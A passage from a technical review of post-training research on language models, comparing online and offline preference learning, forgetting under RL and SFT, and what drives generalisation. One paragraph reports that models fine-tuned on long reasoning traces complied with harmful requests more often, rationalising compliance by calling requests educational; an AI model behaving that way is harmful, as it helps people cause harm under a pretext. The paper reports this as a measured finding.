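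Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. That is well short of proof, because other explanations fit the same results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. On ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate because it was not given the summary that determined the score. The researchers also measured the complexity of the reward model and the policy only by network size.

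The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close once there are enough human judgements, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew to its full size. Swamy and colleagues answer that the policy may need far more data than the dataset contains. This could be true, but it leaves the prediction untested.

One of their results fits the hypothesis rather badly. In the experiment with GPT-4o's judgements, the offline and online pairs both came from the SFT model. Online DPO from that model won 58.8% of comparisons and offline DPO won 56.8%, a gap of two points. If most of the gain came from learning a judge first, we would expect the gap to stay near six points. Sampling from the updated policy brought a much larger gain, although it also involved another pass of training.

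### Responses the data leaves out

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, blame poor coverage instead. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. The dataset only ever compares a with b, and labellers prefer a. Two policies might come out of training:

| | a | b | c | KL(policy‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
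| Steady policy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Drifted policy | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.83 |

Both trained policies make response a eight times as likely as response b. With β at 0.1, both therefore have a DPO loss of 0.595, and the data don't favour either policy. But sampling from the drifted policy gives response c about nine times out of ten. The average of log(π/π_ref) over all the samples estimates the KL divergence, which online training can penalise.

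The penalty gives only partial protection. With β at 0.1, the drifted policy's penalty is only 0.15 larger than the steady one's. The drifted policy would still do better on the online training objective if the reward model scored c more than 0.19 points above the average of a and b, weighted eight to one. That could happen, because the reward model's training data contains no judgements of c either.

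Song and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. For each response, they divide its probability under a given policy by its probability under the reference policy, which supplies the data. They measure coverage by the largest of these ratios. It is 9.1 for the drifted policy and 1.8 for the steady one. They show that DPO is guaranteed to give a good result only if this largest ratio is bounded for every possible policy. In their counterexample, DPO scores two responses almost correctly but makes both slightly too unlikely. The leftover probability goes to a third response that the reference policy never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

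RL needs good coverage only for policies near the reference, because its penalty keeps it there:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{\beta}$$

where R_max is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. The guarantee can be very loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20, while no policy in the three-response example can have a divergence above 2.3.

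The proof also shows only that DPO may end up with a bad policy, not that it usually will. Real networks generalise from one response to similar ones. In a simplified model with shared features, Song and colleagues show that DPO can give probability to the best response even when the dataset omits it, while the probability of every response in the dataset falls or stays the same. A fall in the probability of winning responses therefore doesn't always mean the policy is getting worse.

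To test the theory, they built a hybrid method called HyPO, which trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and also samples fresh responses to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. Nobody judges these samples, and there is no reward model. On forum summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 and from 69 to 49, respectively. A lower KL divergence may have a separate benefit, since *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) links it to less forgetting.

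HyPO's results show that fresh samples can help even without a judge, which the hypothesis about easy judging does not explain. But HyPO's win rates were still lower than full online RL's. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may leave out part of the benefit and suggest that the reward model may generalise better than the policy.

Three of the researchers also worked on the later study by Swamy and colleagues, which makes four objections to coverage as the whole explanation:

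- Adding a KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap.
- SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.
- Online methods also win on tasks where staying close to the reference policy is of little use.
- In the Pythia experiments, online and offline training used the same form of regularisation, yet the gap remained.

The third objection is the strongest, because better control of drift should help little on such tasks. The fourth is less convincing, because the DPO loss restrains a policy only through the responses in its training pairs. The same loss can therefore restrain a policy well when those responses are its own samples and badly when they are another model's. In the three-response example, c would affect the loss as soon as it appeared in a pair.

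### How one round can improve the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses how coverage changes when a policy trains in rounds, each time on its own latest responses. If a good response appears once in a thousand samples at first, even a large batch contains only a few examples of it. Once an update has made that response more common, a batch of the same size provides much more information about it.

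In the proof, the policy's parameters start within some distance r of the target policy's parameters. After a round with n judged pairs, the squared distance is at most about

$$r_{\mathrm{next}}^2 \approx \frac{A}{n}\, C(r)$$

where A depends on the problem and C(r) is the worst coverage at distance r, with larger values meaning worse coverage. As r shrinks, C(r) shrinks too, so the next round is more accurate.

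For example, if C(r) = exp(2r), an upper limit that always holds, and A/n = 0.005, a policy that starts at distance 3 reaches 1.42 after one round, then 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08 after the next three. An offline learner keeps sampling from the starting policy, which has poor coverage. By the same formula, it reaches only 0.71 with four batches of data and would need more than 300 to reach 0.08.

The proof assumes that the log-probabilities depend linearly on known features and that the model can represent the target policy. More importantly, it assumes that someone judges every new batch according to the true preferences. Those judgements add new information in every round, so the theory does not resolve the paradox in the opening example, where a reward model supplied all the new judgements. The theory applies more directly to mathematics training with an answer checker, where Lanchantin and colleagues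 found that a sampler could lag by 100 steps without harm. In the theory, too, the policy improves by refreshing the sampler between large batches, not at every step.

The theory might also reconcile the two conflicting rules about weak models. The proof guarantees improvement only when each batch is large enough to contain useful evidence about good responses. When batches meet that threshold, a model that rarely writes good responses gains the most from sampling, as Tajwar and colleagues found. Otherwise, varied responses from elsewhere may be the better choice, as they were for Phi-2, though nobody has tested whether Phi-2 was below the threshold.

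*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also includes a result in favour of fixed data. If half of each batch comes from a carefully chosen fixed set of responses, training converges in two rounds, however poor the starting policy's coverage. But choosing that set requires knowing which features matter, and developers of language models don't know this.

The size of the theoretical advantage depends on what is measured. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) considers only whether the reward model ranks the best response first. If the best response leads every other by a fixed margin, and the true reward is among those the model can learn, the expected offline error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. In earlier results that Kang cites, the error in the full policy falls only in proportion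 to one over that number. A developer who only needs the top answer may therefore have less reason to sample from the current model. The exponential decline can still be slow, because its rate depends on how clearly the reference policy's samples show which response is best.

### When the models cannot represent the truth

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the networks can represent the right answer. They compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the two-step method of fitting a reward model and then running RL. With unlimited data and perfect training, the result depends on which network falls short:

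| Can represent the true reward | Can represent the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two networks have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

When the reward model is adequate but the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy that best predicts human choices, which may not be the one with the highest reward. When the policy network is adequate but the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF optimises the wrong target, while DPO avoids the error because it doesn't fit a separate reward model.

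Shi and colleagues also examine a version of online DPO that receives true preference judgements on fresh samples. It can beat both other methods when the two networks have the same limits, but if only the policy network is too limited, even fresh samples do not always let online DPO match RLHF.

Another result supports the idea that judging is easier to learn. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses, where the first token's reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can find those features with on the order of k log d comparisons, while DPO needs on the order of d. DPO needs more because the first token's probability in the best policy also depends on what the reference policy would write next, which can involve all the features. With 10,000 features of which ten matter, the reward model needs roughly 90 comparisons and DPO needs 10,000, ignoring constants.

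The construction assumes part of its conclusion. The reward model learns with a method that looks for solutions with few features, whereas ordinary language model training has no such explicit rule. The theorem shows how a preference for simple reward models could reduce the data needed, but not how strong that preference is in real networks.

Shi and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last part. The results matched the theory when only one of the two was weak. When both were weak, a gap remained, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially poor reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models did better than DPO's implicit ones as data became scarcer.

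The four cases are easier to use after an experiment than before one, because a developer cannot check whether a network can represent the best policy without knowing what that policy is. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy usually falls short more than the reward model does, which would favour RLHF, but the evidence comes from simplified tasks and small models.

### Where the accounts predict different results

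The two main explanations of the original gap are that judging is easier to learn and that fixed data has poor coverage. Both can be partly right, but some experiments have different implications for each.

| Experiment | If judging is easier to learn | If coverage is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a KL penalty on fresh, unjudged samples to DPO | No gain | Gap closes | Part of the gap closes |
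| Shorten summaries to two words | Gap closes | Gap shrinks | 1.3 points remain |
| Collect more human judgements | Gap closes eventually | Gap shrinks as coverage improves | Roughly constant so far |
| Train offline on an online run's pairs, shuffled | Gap closes | Gap closes | Most of the gap remains on most datasets |

The first row is evidence that neither easy judging nor coverage is the only cause. Neither explanation accounts well for the last row, because the shuffled pairs in the Google DeepMind study had the same coverage and the same judge as the online run. These theories compare the policies that perfect training would reach, or the amount of data it would need, and the order of the examples affects neither. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is purely statistical and leaves out optimisation. Any part of the gap that depends on order must come from the path training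 takes from one policy to the next, which none of these proofs describes for a real network.

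## Experiments on forgetting and distance from the starting model

The path training takes can also affect which old skills a model loses. A model trained on chemistry questions may get worse at following instructions or writing code, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT, even without a KL penalty, and they attribute the difference to implicit regularisation towards the starting model.

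This explanation claims that training on fresh samples keeps a model close to where it started, and that this closeness protects its old skills. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right.

### The nearest policy that is always right

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. The starting model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the common acceptable answer with probability 0.3 and the rare one with probability 0.1.

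| Policy | Wrong | Common | Rare | KL(trained‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Nearest always-right policy | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Always gives the common answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always gives the rare answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The last three policies all get the full reward. The one closest to the starting model makes both acceptable answers 2.5 times as likely, which keeps their ratio at three to one, and its divergence is log 2.5, or 0.92. Sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers produces exactly this distribution. SFT trains the model to match whatever distribution the labels have. If the labels always give the rarer acceptable answer, matching them raises the divergence to 2.30 and earns no extra reward.

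Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the always-right policy nearest to the starting model. The proof treats RL as repeatedly discarding the wrong samples and fitting the policy to the rest. It assumes that each fit is nearly exact and that the available policies form a mathematically convenient family, which a neural network's policies generally do not.

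Real RL takes small steps instead. In the example, if the model has one adjustable score per answer, a small step raises the common answer by a larger factor than the rare one, so the ratio between them rises above three to one. But even if the rare answer disappeared, the divergence would reach only 1.20, far below the divergence from imitating the wrong labels.

### One curve for RL and SFT

For their main comparison, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Because a badly chosen setting can exaggerate the forgetting caused by either method, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. RL left the language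 models' scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered scores on the old ones much more, especially after training on mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed a model that took less compute to train, so they taught a small network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, and likewise for odd digits, so the task had many perfect solutions. For each of five training methods, they collected about 500 results, including some from partway through training, and compared the drop in accuracy on clothing with KL(start‖trained), measured on the digits.

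The RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve relating KL to forgetting. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Fits using measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the fit between KL and forgetting was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

The theorem and the table above use KL(trained‖start), which had an R² of 0.93 in the digit experiment. KL(start‖trained) was a slightly better predictor, but it is infinite for every always-right policy in the table, because the starting model sometimes gives an answer that those policies never give. Real networks give every answer some probability, so for them it is finite, and both directions favour the same solution. If the wrong answer keeps a probability of 1% and the other two keep their three-to-one ratio, KL(start‖trained) is 2.09. If the rare answer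 takes 98% and the others keep 1% each, it is 3.25.

In the most informative test, Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether SFT could do as well as RL with better labels. For each digit, they calculated the always-correct label distribution closest to the starting network's and drew the labels from it. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. Sampling during training was therefore not essential in this small network, since fixed data worked as well or better if it came from a policy close to the starting one.

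### Less forgetting, but a weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that models forget less with RL. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested each model on the other two tasks and on mathematics and safety. When Llama 3.1 8B learned MMLU from a larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests. With GRPO, an RL method, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing.

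Chen and colleagues attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. SFT caused far less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of every pass through the prompts.

But they found only a moderate relationship between forgetting and KL(start‖trained), with a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 in a linear fit. In their two smallest models, GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting on every task, as expected. But when they compared SFT on a larger model's answers with SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, the method with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of six cases.

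Some of the weakness may come from the measurement. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples and pooled tasks whose typical divergences differed widely. After GRPO on Countdown, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a divergence of 35 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After SFT on its own answers to MMLU, it had a divergence of only 3 but lost 14 points. Pooling cannot explain the four reversals, however, because each compares two versions of one model trained on the same task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship is "still not fully understood".

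SFT on the starting model's own correct answers fits the nearest-policy theory poorly. For any given prompt, those answers are samples from the nearest always-right policy, the same kind of target that outperformed RL in the digit experiment. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after learning MMLU this way, more than it lost after imitating a larger model. It also ended up far from its starting point even though its target was close, with a divergence of 39, compared with 4 after GRPO. Possibly it overfitted the sampled answers instead of learning the distribution they came from.

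### Two directions towards the target

Chen and colleagues have a different explanation, based on the model's divergence from its target rather than from the starting model. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. We might therefore expect SFT to cause less forgetting than RL, which minimises KL(model‖target).

They examined this with simulated policies shaped like bell curves. One hump of the target represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the policy had only one hump, SFT did forget slightly less than RL. By the time the policy overlapped 90% with the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL.

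The result reversed when the policy had two humps, one already on the old knowledge and the other some way from the new task. SFT's samples all came from the new task, so SFT stretched the second hump towards them and also took probability from the first, which reduced the old overlap by 0.12. RL's samples came from the policy itself, and RL moved the second hump to the new task while leaving the first almost where it was. When the new task was much further away, RL also caused forgetting.

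*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves related results for mixtures of this kind. SFT on new-task data alone drives the weight of the old hump to zero, while RL preserves it. But the target in the RL theorem explicitly includes the old hump and the SFT data does not, so the two methods differ in their targets as well as in the direction of KL. It is also unclear what would count as a hump in a real language model, so the simulations are more useful for building intuition than for explaining the mechanism.

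### Slower training can close most of the gap

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reran these experiments and provides the strongest evidence against a special role for on-policy data. It kept SFT on another model's answers but lowered the batch size and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on older tasks, in percentage points.

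| Llama model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

For the larger model, most of the reported difference in forgetting came from the SFT settings. The smaller model still forgot less with GRPO than with SFT. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on a model's own answers and found that the model learned too little, but smaller batches also give the model more updates in the same number of passes over the data.

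Tuning did not always help this much. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on bar exam questions, it lost 9.9 points on older tasks even with the best SFT setting that Joshi and colleagues found. It lost 5.4 points, and learned more, with an on-policy method in which it learned from a copy of itself that could see the correct answer. The original comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues already included a range of learning rates, so poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the gap they found. Heavy losses are also still common. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points in general capabilities after SFT.

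Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the possible causes more cleanly by training small students to match larger teachers. They varied which model generated the responses, the direction of the KL loss between student and teacher, and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average scores on older tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of the other two choices. In a finer sweep on one task, students trained on their own samples forgot slightly more in nearly every comparison. In these experiments, neither fresh data nor the direction of KL protected the older skills, contrary to what Chen and colleagues' account suggests. This result may not carry over to RL, because a teacher's score on every token is a very different signal from a single reward.

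These results don't refute the claim about distance, because smaller updates may leave the model closer to its starting point. Joshi and colleagues did not report the KL divergence, which would test this. The choice of teacher can also affect forgetting by changing how far the student moves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in another Qwen model, whose own responses were presumably more similar to the demonstrations.

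In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) partly explain the effect of learning rate. They fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters at different learning rates and compared checkpoints that fitted the training data equally well. The checkpoints trained at higher learning rates had forgotten more, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the starting model. For a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but the improvement in the loss levelled off. Large steps therefore caused more rotation for the same improvement. This is implicit regularisation in ordinary SFT, without RL or fresh sampling.

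### When distance and forgetting come apart

On-policy training can also move a model far from its starting point. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. One method was self-distillation, in which a version of the model with access to extra feedback scored every token of the model's own responses. With this method, the model scored 56.4% on mathematics after the first stage but 34.4% after the last. In a variant whose teacher changed quickly, scores fell almost to zero. GRPO, which is also on-policy, finished above the starting model in every category. Self-distillation changed the model's weights and responses more than GRPO did. The result is evidence that on-policy data alone doesn't prevent forgetting, but it fits the claim that forgetting depends on distance from the starting model.

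Other results don't fit the original finding. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL-trained model kept more of its earlier skills than an SFT model despite a larger KL(start‖trained). They did not directly test the original finding, because they used only one 3-billion-parameter model, began RL from the SFT model, and measured the divergence on the older tasks instead of the new one. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses another measure of distance between outputs. By that measure, an SFT model and a model trained by on-policy distillation had drifted almost equally far, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%.

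*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the relationship between KL and forgetting in models that had learned new facts from documents. The correlation was moderately positive on one dataset but often negative on another. Each correlation was based on only six points, so the results can't establish that forgetting generally falls as KL rises, but they do make it doubtful that forgetting always rises with KL.

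Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, controlled distance directly. They had a model generate text resembling its pre-training data, then penalised KL(start‖trained) on that text while the model learned a new task. Forgetting almost disappeared. This is less surprising than the digit result, because a model that responds to old material as it did before has, almost by definition, not forgotten it. The finding by Shenfeld and colleagues is more surprising because they measured divergence only on prompts from the new task, and it still predicted failures on unrelated ones.

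Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know what in the network connects forgetting to distance from the starting model. They suggest that new learning may interfere with the features behind old skills, or that the network may run out of capacity. Marek and colleagues have evidence that capacity matters in extreme cases. A very small model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn more Spanish without getting worse at English, even with the penalty. But models with spare capacity also forget when they train at a high learning rate without such a penalty, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

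The lost skills may not be gone. Joshi and colleagues found that, at the highest learning rates, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model had to write a response, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests that mainly required choosing between given answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the skills that improved most during post-training also declined most after further fine-tuning. Some forgetting may therefore be a return to the habits of a pre-trained model, with much of the knowledge intact. A single KL figure cannot distinguish this from a real loss of knowledge.

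For now, KL divergence is a useful predictor of forgetting within some tasks and models, but there is no known threshold that developers could apply to a new case. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would not require testing the old skills. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss distinguished mild forgetting from severe. They did not try KL on the new task, and their runs would be good for testing it because they had similar gains but very different losses of old skills.

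## Experiments that separate the source of the data from the training signal

RL may also help models apply new skills in unfamiliar situations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. In one of its tasks, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse.

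The experiment could not show which part of RL was responsible for the result, although the paper's title became a slogan. RL and SFT differ in where the responses come from, how training scores them, and which examples change the model. Two hybrid methods share some of these features with RL and others with SFT.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Training signal | Prompts that produce updates |
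|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's answers | The other model | Imitate every token | All |
| On-policy SFT | The current model | Imitate every token of accepted responses | Those with an accepted response |
| RL with GRPO | The current model | One score per response, relative to its group | Those with both good and bad responses |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | A teacher's score for every token | All |

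To isolate a factor, researchers try to change one column and leave the others alone.

### Leaving out the hardest examples

GRPO in effect skips prompts whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this accidental filter gives RL its advantage, because it concentrates training on questions of medium difficulty.

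Lu and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. The model answered each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of questions from each group. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model after it learned to name objects in photographs.

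| Training questions | Similar photographs | Artistic renditions of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 |

Training on hard questions helped the model as much on photographs as training on medium ones did, but it greatly lowered accuracy on unfamiliar images. Filtering the full dataset by difficulty also helped. Across four unfamiliar test sets, ordinary SFT averaged 57.6%, GRPO 59.5%, SFT on medium questions alone 60.4%, and SFT on easy and medium questions together 61.1% (calculated from the paper's four scores; the paper prints 62.1%). Hard questions made up only 13.5% of the data. Even a 5% share lowered accuracy on the artistic images by 3.7 points, possibly because hard questions produce larger updates.

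This supports a narrower claim than the original hypothesis. GRPO's filter also discards easy questions, but keeping them did no harm, so the benefit seems to come from dropping the hard ones. Filtering also doesn't always make up for the lack of RL. Most of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 50.6% on the artistic images, compared with 45.0% for medium-only SFT.

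### Training for longer, on better solutions

Some comparisons may have stopped SFT too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems. A larger model had written the solutions, including the long chains of thought in which it tried ideas and checked them. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base showed the usual pattern: it was much better at mathematics, with small gains or losses elsewhere.

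They then continued training to eight passes. Scores on many other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they started. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Model size mattered too, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on the same data.

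The quality of the solutions also mattered. When Ren and colleagues replaced them with short human-written ones of uneven quality, the 14-billion-parameter model scored below its starting point, at 38.4% on GPQA-Diamond and 20.4% on LiveCodeBench. Long solutions to the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, which contain no science or programming, raised those scores to 53.0% and 43.8%. The model seems to have learned general habits such as checking steps and abandoning approaches that fail.

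Models that learned those habits from long solutions also complied with harmful requests more often, which a comparison that measured only reasoning would have missed. Ren and colleagues found signs of the model rationalizing compliance, for instance by calling the request educational, in 67.3% of its responses to such requests. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the exploratory working, and 6.3% before either kind of training.

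Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO starting from the same model, with the same problems and number of updates, and SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests. This doesn't establish that SFT generalises better, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and the SFT data contained a stronger model's solutions.

### Matching the number and variety of responses

RL usually trains on more responses than SFT. In a typical comparison, GRPO samples eight responses per problem while SFT uses one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. The starting model averaged 33.8 and the RL-trained model 43.8. The table shows the SFT results.

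| Who wrote the SFT responses | One correct response per problem | As many responses as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |

SFT matched RL when trained on enough responses from the RL-trained model. A mixture in which 10% of the responses came from Qwen3-14B reached 44.4, slightly above RL, but Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

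About 71% of the roughly 138,000 responses in the larger datasets had wrong final answers. Hou and colleagues included these because RL also trains on wrong responses, although RL pushes the model away from them and SFT trains it to imitate them. Adding them still improved the results, perhaps because many contain sound intermediate steps.

Hou and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of solution methods in the data. They used a language model to label the methods and found 138. A dataset with one response per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, one with eight covered 132, and the samples generated during RL covered 137. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of responses, with the same total compute, gave worse results, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. When they removed responses that used rare methods from the data, the trained model used those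 methods 40 times instead of 108 in its correct answers on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They did not report whether its overall score fell.

Ren and colleagues found the opposite, that repeating examples worked better than using more of them. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond and one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. The two results may be compatible, because long solutions from a different model are hard to learn and may need several passes, whereas responses from a close relative of the model are easier to learn, so new examples help more than repeated ones.

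Part of the gap that Hou and colleagues set out to explain may have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, but the model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1%. This suggests that it often failed to answer in a form the grading software could read. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points between that model and the RL-trained one. RL may have taught the model to state its answers clearly, or SFT may have made its answers less clear.

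The SFT that matched RL also depended on RL, because an RL-trained model wrote most or all of the training responses. As in the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, a fixed dataset was enough, but producing it required RL.

### Resampling with a yes-or-no filter

On-policy SFT keeps the fresh samples and strips down the reward. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, used it to shorten the answers of models that already reasoned well. They arrived at the method by simplifying GRPO:

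1. They dropped the KL penalty, because a program that checks answers and counts tokens, unlike a reward model, stays accurate as the policy drifts.
2. They stopped dividing each reward by the group's standard deviation.
3. They stopped subtracting the group's average, so a bad response now has no effect, where GRPO would push the model away from it.
4. They set the reward to one for a correct response of at most 3,500 tokens, and to zero for any other.

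Leaving aside how responses of different lengths are weighted, the remaining update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y\ \text{is correct and short}\}\ \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where π_old is the current model or a very recent version of it, and the bold 1 equals one for accepted responses and zero for the rest. This is the ordinary SFT update, applied to the model's own accepted responses.

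On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 10,178 tokens per answer to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model's answers became 70% shorter, and its accuracy fell by half a point.

To test the effect of resampling, Zhao and colleagues compared this with a version that resampled less often. They collected enough responses for 50 steps at once, trained on them, and repeated the cycle seven times. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers became only a little shorter, and its accuracy dropped substantially. Both versions used the same writer and filter, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of fresh data, though only for one model on one benchmark.

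This result is surprising because Lanchantin and colleagues found that samples up to 100 steps old did no harm in mathematics training. The difference may lie in the goal, because when training shortens answers, older samples soon reflect the length it is meant to reduce. The two experiments also used different losses, and DPO's includes a reference policy that limits drift.

The filter in Zhao and colleagues' method is a reward with two values, although they call the method "reward-free". Their experiment shows that a model can learn to be brief without graded rewards or penalties for bad responses, but not that it can do so without any information about which responses are good.

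With the loss averaged within each response, which gives the tokens of short responses more weight, both response length and accuracy collapsed towards zero after about 250 steps. Dividing each response's summed loss by the length of the longest response in the batch kept training stable. A comparison of SFT with RL that overlooked this setting could have attributed the collapse to the wrong cause.

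### Replacing the reward with a teacher

On-policy distillation also trains on the student's own samples, but a teacher model supplies the signal. The student writes a response, and at every position both models give a probability to each possible next token. The loss adds up the divergence between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

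where π is the student, π_T the teacher, and y_{<t} the tokens the student has written so far. Comparing every token in the vocabulary is expensive, so many developers use only the one the student chose:

$$\ell_t = \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

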